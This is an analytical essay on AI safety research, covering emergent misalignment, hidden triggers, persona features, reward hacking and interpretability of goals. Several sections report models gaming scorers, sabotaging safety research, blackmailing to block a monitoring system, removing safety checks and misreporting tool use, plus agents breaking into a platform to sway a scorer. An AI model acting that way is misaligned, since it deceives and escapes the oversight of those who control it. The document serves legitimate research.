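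The standard test has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and another language model judges the answers. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent of the time when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

The original study had two controls. In one, the assistant wrote secure code. In the other, it gave the same insecure answers as in the main experiment, but the user had asked for insecure code and given a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. Neither control produced broad misbehaviour, so the insecure code alone can't explain the main result. The same flawed program suggests a helpful assistant when a teacher has asked for it, but not when the assistant slips the flaw into a customer's code.

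The effect isn't specific to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Training on good advice about the same subjects had no such effect.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. Another result from Wang and colleagues suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. If emergent misalignment were only lost safety training, this version should have shown it from the start. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7 per cent on their misalignment test, with the bad answers confined to a few narrow areas. It became broadly misaligned only after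 training on bad advice.

The exact rates are less reliable than the contrast with the controls. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or threshold used to score the same answers substantially shifts the measured rate. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that narrow fine-tuning causes misalignment, but calls the effect brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but this depended largely on the length of the training answers. After the researchers equalized the lengths, they could move the models back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour.

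### Misbehaviour that needs a trigger

Developers rarely train a model on bad examples alone, so Dubiński and colleagues diluted the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the examples, under 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25 per cent. With that instruction, the rate was still 22 per cent when only 20 per cent of the examples were insecure code.

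They got a similar result with a second dataset that contained recipes instead of code. Fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient, and all other dishes were safe. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 20 per cent poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

In both experiments, the trigger brought out bad behaviour on many subjects, not just insecure code or poisonous recipes. Dubiński and colleagues describe these models as having different personas for different contexts. The maze network's dependence on context looks modest by comparison, since context only affected which of two places it went to.

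Some misalignment also seems to remain after later ordinary training, though the evidence for this is thinner. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, 0.41 per cent of its answers were misaligned when it was given the Python instruction, about ten times the rate without it. That is roughly ten of 2,400 answers, from three training runs with 100 answers to each of eight questions.

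The triggers can be hard to guess. In another experiment, the training data included 90 questions whose answers fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Each question asked for an unusual answer format. After training, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31 per cent of answers, but only when the question asked for that format. The researchers then repeated the training with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. In nine of ten runs, this nearly eliminated the Hitler answers when they later left the system prompt out. When they restored it, the rate was close to 100 per cent. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the Hitler answers back at substantial rates.

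Models whose training differed only in the random seed responded differently to the same trigger. With one prompt, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others claimed it 90 per cent of the time. As with the agents that preferred different colours of line, someone who knew the whole training set could not have predicted how each model would respond.

These results support the claim that a language model's tendencies can depend on context, at least after this kind of fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence that a model has several *goals*, because the tests mostly collect single answers to questions. Recommending a bank robbery doesn't show that a model would work towards anything over many steps.

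### Directions and characters inside the models

Several groups looked for the source of this behaviour in the models' activations. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues computed the average difference in activations between a fine-tuned model's misaligned and aligned answers. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, adding this vector made an aligned model misaligned. Removing the same direction from many misaligned models made them more aligned, which suggests that the fine-tunes had something in common. Soligo's group also found separate vectors for particular kinds of misbehaviour.

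Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, the tool Spies and colleagues had used on maze-solving transformers. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features, learned from part of GPT-4o's pretraining text. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning it on bad examples, and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose. Then they steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most increased misalignment.

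The strongest of these features responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the toxic persona feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features increased factual errors.

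The size of these features' effect on misalignment is unsurprising, because the researchers selected them for it. It is more informative that the researchers found them without looking for characters, and that the features' activations separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The toxic persona feature also rose when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, before the models gave any misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had an easy case, since they knew what misbehaviour to look for and could compare the model before and after a short period of training.

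Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Steering with one feature in the largest model made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on bad advice. Steering with randomly chosen features produced almost no misalignment, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction. Only a fifth of the features that looked relevant could cause misalignment. In two of the models, subtracting the feature that caused the most misalignment did not reliably restore good behaviour after fine-tuning. A feature that can cause misalignment is therefore not necessarily the one through which fine-tuning causes it.

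These findings are the closest analogue so far in language models to the cheese-tracking channels, because researchers can identify a small set of features and change behaviour by editing them. They also raise a new version of the question of whether the edit changes a motive or a perception. The toxic persona feature responds when a text quotes an unpleasant character, so it represents something about the text. But a language model continues whatever text it is given, and its representation of the speaker partly determines what it writes next. When the model writes the assistant's words, a representation of the assistant as a villain therefore works like a motive.

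### Choosing among characters

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment by the many kinds of characters a model learns to imitate in pretraining, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, so the model also shows more of their other behaviour.

A simplified model makes the explanation more concrete. Suppose the assistant's answers are a mixture of what different characters *k* would write, with weights *w*ₖ:

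P(answer | prompt) = Σₖ *w*ₖ · *p*ₖ(answer | prompt)

If training updates the weights by Bayes' rule, each example changes the odds between a malicious character and a helpful one:

new odds = old odds × *p*(answer | prompt, malicious) / *p*(answer | prompt, helpful)

If the malicious character starts at odds of one to a million and is twice as likely as the other character to write each insecure answer, the odds are about even after 20 examples. When the user has asked for insecure code, both characters are about equally likely to write it, so the odds hardly change, as in the control with legitimate requests. To account for triggers, the weight on each character would also have to depend on the prompt.

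Real fine-tuning is more complicated than this. After 6,000 examples, only about 20 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, whereas on this simple account the malicious character should have taken over completely.

Reinforcement learning is a stronger test of the explanation, because the model learns from a score and has no written answers to copy. Wang and colleagues trained versions of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by rewarding incorrect answers. Many of these versions also became misaligned, and their written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. This suggests that the misaligned character was already available in the model and that a simple reward was enough to bring it out.

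Vetter and colleagues tried to find where the characters came from. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. A story about a villain doesn't link the villain to the assistant, which would explain the difference. But the questions and answers also differed in style, so the experiment doesn't establish this explanation.

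### Cheating that spreads

Developers sometimes accidentally reward a model for the wrong behavior. A model is reward hacking when it gets reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program exit before the tests run.

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported on models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks in training environments like those used for Anthropic's own products. The models also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. According to Dubiński and colleagues, later safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

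Changing only the training prompt, so that it presented the cheating as acceptable, reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. The models still cheated, and the reward for cheating was the same.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, ran a smaller version of this experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a correct program would fail and a cheating one would pass. The models that learned to cheat eventually did so nearly every time.

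The researchers then measured misalignment as the average of ten scores between 0 and 1. One score came from a scenario in which the model could use blackmail to stop the deployment of a system that would monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague to get its own role expanded. Models that learned to cheat without an inoculation prompt became more misaligned, while those that cheated under one scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

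Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's view of cheating before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then gave favourable answers about reward hacking and defended them in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. A model's statements about a behaviour are evidently a poor guide to how learning that behaviour will change the model.

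Other documents did have the intended effect. They linked reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that actions should be judged by their outcomes. When the model later learned to cheat, it gave consequentialist reasons for ethical choices more often. Learning to cheat without these documents made no meaningful difference. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents like these can create a new association in a model more easily than they can override one learned in pretraining.

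These experiments both support and complicate the claim that training history predicts goals. Both what developers reward and how they describe it matter. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) found that even 1 per cent of cheating examples in the fine-tuning data could be enough for cheating to resurface and spread in later reinforcement learning. But the reward record alone would not have predicted that the same cheating would lead to blackmail in one model and consequentialism in another. The model's state before fine-tuning provides some of the missing information. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's activations on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards.

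The results don't always agree. The UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in its replication. Wang and colleagues studied an o3-mini model that had learned to cheat about 80 per cent of the time, and it gave no misaligned answers on their main test. But it more often claimed to have used tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks when they got in the way of its task.

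### Whether the preferences add up

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied what ordinary models prefer, whereas the experiments above all alter a model and look for misbehaviour. They showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had them choose one from each pair. They then tested whether each model's choices fit a single utility function. A good fit would support the view that a model has one set of values rather than many context-dependent ones.

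Their method gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), since a model may choose differently on different occasions. The probability that it prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. The larger the model, the better its choices fitted this formula. The largest models preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in under 1 per cent of triples, whereas coin flips would produce such a cycle a quarter of the time.

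Some of the preferences were disturbing. By the researchers' calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This figure needs some care. They fitted the utility of *N* lives in a country as *a* ln *N* + *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is

*N*₁/*N*₂ = e^((*b*₂ − *b*₁)/*a*)

When the numbers have little effect on a model's choices, *a* is small, and even a slight preference for one country's name produces a very large exchange rate. A ten-to-one rate may therefore reflect low sensitivity to quantity as much as a strong preference about nationality.

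Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether such preferences hold up when the outcomes change slightly. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from the least to the most attractive, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. If a model has coherent values, its probability of choosing the outcome should never fall as the outcome improves:

*p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ … ≤ *p*₇

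An average of 59.5 per cent of the 3,000 comparisons passed across 16 model configurations. The table gives the results for the six models tested both with and without written reasoning.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
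| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Coherence did not rise steadily with size in the GPT-5.4 family, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues found across models. Reasoning usually improved coherence. When comparing two versions directly, the models chose the better one over 97 per cent of the time.

The test can mislead in both directions. Most of the curves rose overall, but a single small dip is enough to fail. A model can also pass by making the same choice for all seven versions, because equal probabilities count as a pass. Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves, so its high score may partly mean that the improvements did not change its choices.

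*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the coherence Mazeika and colleagues found survived translation into seven languages and changes to phrasing and option labels, so critics who often object that such preferences depend on wording are only partly right. Larger changes of context are more of a problem. The same paper argues that the setting in which developers deploy a model changes its preferences, and *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values a model shows in short answers and in long ones.

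The most relevant test of a model's motives is whether it acts on its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility in over 60 per cent of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. But these are still stated choices. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models outcomes the models had said they preferred in return for good essays, translations and other writing. The models apparently did not work harder for these outcomes, although people usually work a little harder for something they say they want. Zhou and Ackerman concluded that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferences work as incentives.

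### Agents that went after the scorer

Most of the evidence so far comes from older or smaller models, and from short training runs designed to produce a particular result. Incidents with frontier agents are more realistic but much harder to interpret. METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to get the test's scorer to accept their cheats (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

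This looks like reward hacking, but it could have either of two motives. The agents may have been pursuing their assigned goal of passing a test, but by forbidden means. Or training may have rewarded passing tests so often that they had become inclined to try to influence the scorer whatever the task. It would help to give similar agents the same tools and a task that nobody scores. If they still looked for a scorer to influence, the second explanation would be better.

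The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents like the one involving Hugging Face and investigate the serious ones. The central questions would be which "motives" caused the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. These questions are still largely open for frontier agents.

### A corner and a character

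The training data for both the maze network and the fine-tuned language models fitted more than one way of behaving, and the difference became visible only in new situations. Going to the top right and looking for cheese from there worked in nearly every training maze. Similarly, insecure code could come from an assistant that is careless about security or from one that is malicious in general.

But the association behind the unintended behaviour comes from a different source in each case. The training mazes paired the corner with the cheese, and anyone could have counted how often the paths to them diverged. Nothing in the insecure-code dataset connects bad code with praise for Nazis. That connection probably comes from pretraining, and outsiders can't inspect most of the text that frontier models learned from. This makes the language model's behaviour harder to predict from its fine-tuning,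 even when the fine-tuning is very simple.

The remedies differ for the same reason. To make an agent seek cheese everywhere, researchers added mazes in which going to the corner failed. Inoculation prompting instead gives the model an innocent explanation for the behaviour being trained, without adding counterexamples.

Reward hacking fits the comparison with the maze less well. In the maze, the corner was a proxy for what training rewarded. A model that tricks the scorer is doing what its training rewards, so the mistake is in the reward. Reward hacking involves unintended generalization like that in the maze only when the model goes from cheating to blackmail or sabotage.

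Language-model agents also acquire something different from what the maze network acquired. The maze network gained one extra destination, the corner, and its other skills stayed much the same. A character learned from text comes with opinions, a tone and a way of treating people, which is why training on a single bad habit can change so much at once. A character may also be easier to displace. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the visible misalignment from GPT-4o with fewer than 200 examples of secure code, though the later results on triggers suggest that tests without the right cue can overstate the recovery. A character need not have a stable goal. A model that writes like a cartoon villain may threaten to take over the world in one answer and do nothing towards it in the next.

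## How much the maze result should change a belief

Someone who was unsure about the goals of frontier models and then read about the maze network would have to decide how far to change their mind. Probability theory has a rule for this. If *C* is a claim about frontier models and *E* is the maze result, then

P(*C* | *E*) / P(not *C* | *E*) = [P(*C*) / P(not *C*)] × [P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)]

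The left side is the odds on the claim after learning the maze result, and the first bracket is the odds before. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim about frontier models is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged.

Let *C* be the claim that researchers can locate parts of a frontier model's goals in a small set of activations, and let *E* be the discovery of the cheese-tracking channels. The table starts from a 50 per cent belief in *C*. Its probabilities are illustrative, since nobody can measure them.

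| Probability of finding the channels if *C* is true | If *C* is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after finding them | Belief if the search had failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 51% | 40% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 57% | 33% |

The top row is for a reader who thinks the search was easy in the maze network. The cheese is a visible object, and the network's channels are laid out like the picture, so the search would probably have succeeded whatever is true of frontier models. When both probabilities are high, their ratio is close to 1. If the channels had an 85 per cent chance of being found even with *C* false, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.85, or 1.18, and the belief can't rise above 54 per cent.

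A failure would have been more informative than this success, because researchers who couldn't find a representation of the cheese in a small maze-solving network would have had little hope of finding one of honesty in a language model.

Four independent findings with a ratio of 1.33 each would have a combined ratio of 3.16 and raise the belief from 50 to 76 per cent. The maze findings should raise it less, because they all come from one network and partly have the same causes. The layout that made the channels easy to find also let the researchers work out which activation to edit, so someone who already knew about the channels should have been less surprised that the edits worked.

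### What Turner's forecasts imply

The same rule can show how informative Turner took the maze to be. His successive forecasts for language models were 60, 35 and 65 per cent, which are odds of 1.5, 0.54 and 1.86. The likelihood ratios were therefore about 0.36 for the failed edits and 3.4 for what came afterwards, giving a net ratio of only 1.24.

The blog post by Mini and colleagues also records Turner's forecast that the technique would work on agents that play Atari video games. His estimate fell from 50 per cent to 30 and then rose to 80, which multiplied the odds by 0.43 and then by 9.3, or by 4 overall. Atari agents typically learn from images and rewards, as the maze network did, so it is reasonable that a few weeks of work on mazes changed his mind more about them than about language models. His last revision for language models also drew on related work, so the maze work alone accounts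 for a factor smaller than 3.4.

The downward revision for language models looks too large. A ratio of 0.36 means he thought the failures were nearly three times as likely if the technique would not work in language models as if it would. But he later got a working top-right vector from a different pair of mazes, so the failures had at least as much to do with which mazes he had compared as with the technique itself.

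### What a single network can refute

One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every trained agent. A commenter on the blog post used the maze network as a counterexample to the view that reinforcement learning selects first for goals that maximize reward in training, and that the biases of the architecture and algorithm only break ties. Reward favoured the cheese over the corner in training, so on this view the network should have learned to go to the cheese wherever it was. The commenter concluded that the result "falsifies" extremely confident versions of the view.

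Another reader replied, "Does anyone do this?" If reward strictly came first, a network that had memorized the right moves for every training maze would beat any network that had learned a general goal. The reader had never really seen anyone predict that, and thought it clear that biases do more than break ties. The maze result therefore refutes a view that few people seem to hold, but it is easily consistent with the more moderate view that reward is the main influence among several.

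The statistics on where the maze network goes refute the claim that an agent rewarded only for reaching an object, in varying places within one region, will learn to pursue that object everywhere. They may not refute the claim that reinforcement learning always produces a single goal, because they are compatible with either one complicated goal or several simple ones.

One case is weak evidence about how common such agents are. Suppose a share *q* of all trained agents have several context-dependent goals. An agent picked at random has them with probability *q*, so finding them in that agent rules out *q* = 0 but favours a share of 80 per cent over one of 40 per cent by only two to one. If researchers pick an agent because it behaves this way, the probability of the result is 1 for every *q* above zero, so the likelihood ratio between any two such shares is 1.

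The maze network is close to this last case. Mini and colleagues write that they chose it "because it exhibits goal misgeneralization". An agent with only one goal can also misgeneralize, so they didn't quite select for the conclusion that the network has several goals. But the main evidence for several goals is that the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and they knew it did this before they started.

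### Other selection effects

The team also chose the network because mazes are easy to visualise and its behaviour is easy to understand as a series of spatial trade-offs, which made them more likely to find something interpretable inside. They then picked the cheese-tracking channels by eye and tuned the strength of their edits to improve retargeting, so the published effects are probably somewhat larger than untuned edits would have produced.

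The mazes shown in the blog post give a biased impression of how the network behaves. The team picked mazes that were interesting and small enough to read. In a footnote, they warn that these mazes present "a somewhat slanted view", because the network goes to the cheese in many test mazes and they wanted examples of both destinations. In the caption, they describe the animation at the top of the post as "selected to look cool".

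The team's expectations also affected its analysis. It had expected a cheese goal and a top-right goal, and at first it dismissed behaviour that fitted neither as an exception. The post corrects this and describes the agent's goals as richer than those two. The team's first regression also had a fourth predictor, the distance from the decision square to the top-right corner. A longer distance seemed to make the network more likely to get the cheese, but the sign reversed when this was the only predictor. The researchers said this confused them, and they later dropped the predictor, treating the result as a statistical artefact. This was sensible, but it means they chose the final three predictors after seeing the data. The signs of those three mostly stayed the same in a second sample of mazes.

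Several facts make it less likely that the team picked out favourable results. At the time of the post, they had looked at only this one of the 15 networks, so they didn't search through many for one with readable channels. Subtracting the cheese vector was the first edit they tried. When they retargeted the agent with all eleven channels, they posted the first three mazes they generated, including one where the retargeting worked badly. They measured the cheese vector's effect on 100 consecutively numbered mazes, not just the striking ones.

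The two main effects also had the same direction in all 13 networks the team compared, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But these networks have the same architecture and were trained on the same game with the same algorithm. If any of these shared features caused the pattern, all 13 would show it, and an agent trained differently might not.

Selection weakens the claim that trained agents commonly have several goals more than it weakens the claim about locating those goals. The ease of the setting mainly weakens the claims about locating and editing them.

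### Animal models and the extrapolator's circle

A small network can also be a source of ideas. Philosophers of biology have debated a similar use of laboratory animals. In 1993, Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks distinguished two ways an animal can serve as a model. It is a hypothetical analogue if experiments on it suggest ideas that researchers then test in people, and a causal analogue if researchers treat its reactions as evidence about people, on the grounds that the same mechanisms are at work in both. *Evaluating animal models* (Degeling and Johnson, 2013) considers this classification influential but flawed, and proposes one based on research practice instead.

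LaFollette and Shanks accepted animals as hypothetical analogues but doubted that they usually make good causal ones. Two species can perform the same function by different mechanisms. For example, pigs and people both get rid of phenol, but mostly through different chemical reactions. Researchers would have to test people to be confident that no such difference matters, and the animal experiments were meant to avoid those tests.

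The cheese vector was a good hypothetical analogue because it suggested an experiment that researchers then ran on language models. Experiments on Llama 2 now provide the best evidence about steering it, and the maze result adds almost nothing. The cheese vector is a much weaker causal analogue, because it and the Llama 2 vectors seem to work for different reasons.

The philosopher Daniel Steel called the general problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To know that a model is relevantly similar to its target, we seem to need the knowledge of the target that we wanted the model to provide. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott asks what justifies the extrapolation if we haven't tested the target, and why we needed the model if we have.

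One way out of the circle is to assume that results carry over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, which Steel calls simple induction. But the less we know about the model and the target, the fewer differences we know of, so ignorance would make extrapolation easier to justify. Another response is to gather much more information about the target, but this can lead back into the circle. Khosrowi argues in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that several econometric methods have this problem, because they require so much knowledge of the target population that researchers could work out the effect from that population alone.

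Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the model, then compare the model and target only at the steps where they are likely to differ in a way that matters. They can skip an earlier step if any difference there would have to show up at a later step that they do compare.

His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that moulds produce. They cause liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and people exposed to them get cancer more often. Nobody could ethically test them on people, so researchers needed another way to learn whether people are more like rats or mice. They compared how the three species break the poisons down. The early phase of metabolism was similar in all three and even faster in mice. In the later phase, mice detoxified the poisons very effectively, whereas rats and people did not. Human cells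 in the laboratory also showed the kind of DNA damage found in rats. Researchers therefore concluded that the rat was the better model, without tracing the whole process in people. Trott notes as a weakness that some comparisons set human cells in a dish against cells in living rats.

*Models and mechanisms*, which also proposes the method, requires any account of animal extrapolation to explain how an inference can be justified despite relevant differences between the model and the target, and how researchers can establish that a model is suitable when they know little about the target. Both requirements apply to neural networks, though researchers have more freedom than toxicologists because they can edit the activations of an open-weight language model without harming anyone. Outsiders still have to extrapolate when they have no access to a company's model, and everyone does when the model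 doesn't exist yet.

### Comparing one maze finding step by step

We can apply comparative process tracing to the finding that a small edit at one layer sends the agent to a different place. The table compares the maze network with GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested on text grids.

| Step | Maze network | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| A layer represents the target's position | Yes, in channels that people can read by eye | Approximately, according to a large probe |
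| Later layers rely on that representation | Largely, though real cheese attracts the agent more than the edits do | No sign of it in 456 replacements at single layers |
| The network turns the position into a move | Some late channels represent directions | Written reasoning usually settles the move |
| The edit keeps working over many moves | Often, if researchers repeat it at every move | Unknown |

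The maze network and GPT-OSS-20B both represent where the target is, but they differ in whether later layers rely on the edited representation. That difference is the most informative part of the comparison, and it means the maze finding doesn't carry over to GPT-OSS-20B on this task.

The taxi model, where edits at one layer did work, is more like the maze network at this step. Its input doesn't state the taxi's current position, whereas the grid stays in the language model's prompt. This suggests that an edit at one layer works when the model can't easily recover the original information elsewhere, which is a more precise hypothesis than "goals are easy to edit". Researchers could test it by giving a language model a grid whose target it has to infer from clues, then checking whether edits at one layer become more effective as the clues become harder to find.

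The comparison fails at the first step for a lasting value such as honesty, because honesty has no position. The toxic persona feature is a closer counterpart to a cheese-tracking channel than anything in the text grids. But subtracting a feature of this kind didn't restore good behaviour in every model, so some models may have other mechanisms that produce misbehaviour, just as the maze network has other mechanisms that lead it to the cheese.

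Steel's shortcut of comparing only a later step is also riskier for neural networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that two networks can produce the same output with different internal algorithms. They are discussing simplified networks that researchers build to imitate larger ones, but the point applies equally to a maze agent and a language model. Both could change their behaviour after an edit even if the steps leading to that change were different.

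Using a result can also change the system it describes. Steel gives the example of an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Villagers were better off at first. But landowners now had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines instead of hiring field workers, and the workers' wages suffered. An accurate account of the village economy before the project would have been wrong about the economy afterwards. Barez and colleagues describe a similar risk for interpretability. Once developers deploy or publish a tool for reading models, capable models may learn to encode information in ways that the tool can't read. Nothing in the maze network's training encouraged it to encode the cheese's location in a way that would be hard to read.

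### The debate over small models

The case for studying small models depends largely on universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn similar features and circuits. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that if universality were true in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and use it for every model. If it were mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to focus on a handful of important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

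Some mechanisms recur across language models. The best-known example is the induction head, a part of the attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to repeat whatever came next. Trott (2025) notes in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that researchers have found induction heads in models of various sizes, where they form at similar points in training and at similar relative depths. He argues that anyone who claims two models have "the same" mechanism should specify how the mechanisms match. They may perform the same function, develop at the same time, have the same position, connect to other parts in the same way, or correspond to similar regions among the weights.

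Trott tested two of these on an even simpler component, heads that attend to the token immediately before the current one. For a sentence of *n* tokens, he scored each head *h* by

*R*ₕ = [1/(*n* − 1)] Σ *A*ₕ(*i*, *i* − 1)

where *A*ₕ(*i*, *i* − 1) is the share of its attention that the head gives from token *i* to the token before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. He calculated this at 16 points in the training of the Pythia models, a family of open language models, using nine random seeds for each of four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters.

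Heads with high scores appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps in models of every size. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95 per cent of the variation in the highest score. In larger models the heads appeared slightly earlier and reached higher scores. Their position was much less consistent than their timing, even between models of the same size trained from different seeds. So someone who had studied only the smallest model could have predicted fairly well when such heads would form in the largest model, but not where they would be.

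This is good evidence that some findings hold across a thirtyfold increase in model size. But the models share the same basic design and training data, and Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output. Attending to the previous token helps predict almost any text, so training pushes every language model towards it. Trott suggests that mechanisms so closely tied to the training objective are the most likely to generalize.

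Goals may be poor candidates by this standard. Every agent in the maze family had to find cheese, and representations of the cheese recur, as expected. Similarly, every Sokoban network needed to plan, and the same kinds of planning filters appeared across random seeds. But which *unintended* goal an agent acquires depends on what its training leaves undecided. Agents trained to find the same yellow line differed in whether they preferred red or green, and language models trained on the same Hitler data responded differently to the same trigger. The argument from universality therefore supports using small networks to study how agents pursue goals more than to predict which goals larger agents will have.

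Critics doubt that even the mechanisms will carry over to large models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that findings from toy models may not apply directly to large real-world networks. It adds that researchers have shown universality only in toy models and for specific tasks. If so, citing universality to justify toy models is partly circular, because most of the evidence for it comes from small models.

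Differences in architecture add to the problem. Barez and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may have more naturally modular circuits than transformers, because each convolution works on a small neighbourhood. They also say that descriptions of circuits in transformers don't transfer directly to convolutional networks. Many recent language models also have layers that send each activation to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Replacing an activation in such a model can change which experts later layers use, so researchers can't easily tell whether the output changed because of the information they replaced or because of the change in experts.

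In partial reply, methods seem to transfer to other models better than findings do. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted steering vectors and several other techniques, with varying success, to architectures quite unlike the standard transformer. They also propose testing interpretability methods on toy models whose mechanisms are known. A small network can be useful for this even if it doesn't resemble a frontier model, because a method that gives the wrong answer where researchers know the right one deserves less trust elsewhere. The maze network only partly suits such tests, since nobody knows its full mechanism, but researchers could train one with a deliberately built-in goal.

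Another objection is that automated tools will soon let researchers analyse each new model directly, so they won't need to generalize from other models. Trott replies that they would still need a theory of which models are alike, and in what respects, to make sense of the results. These tools also can't analyse a model before someone has trained it, and developers would like to know what goals a training method will produce before they use it at full scale.

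A version of Trott's experiment that tested goals would help with this. Researchers could train agents of increasing size, with several seeds at each size, on tasks that don't determine which of the same two goals an agent learns. If the share of agents with each goal changed smoothly with size, small agents would give some basis for predicting larger ones. If the shares changed erratically, even a perfect understanding of the smallest agents would help little in predicting the goals of the largest.
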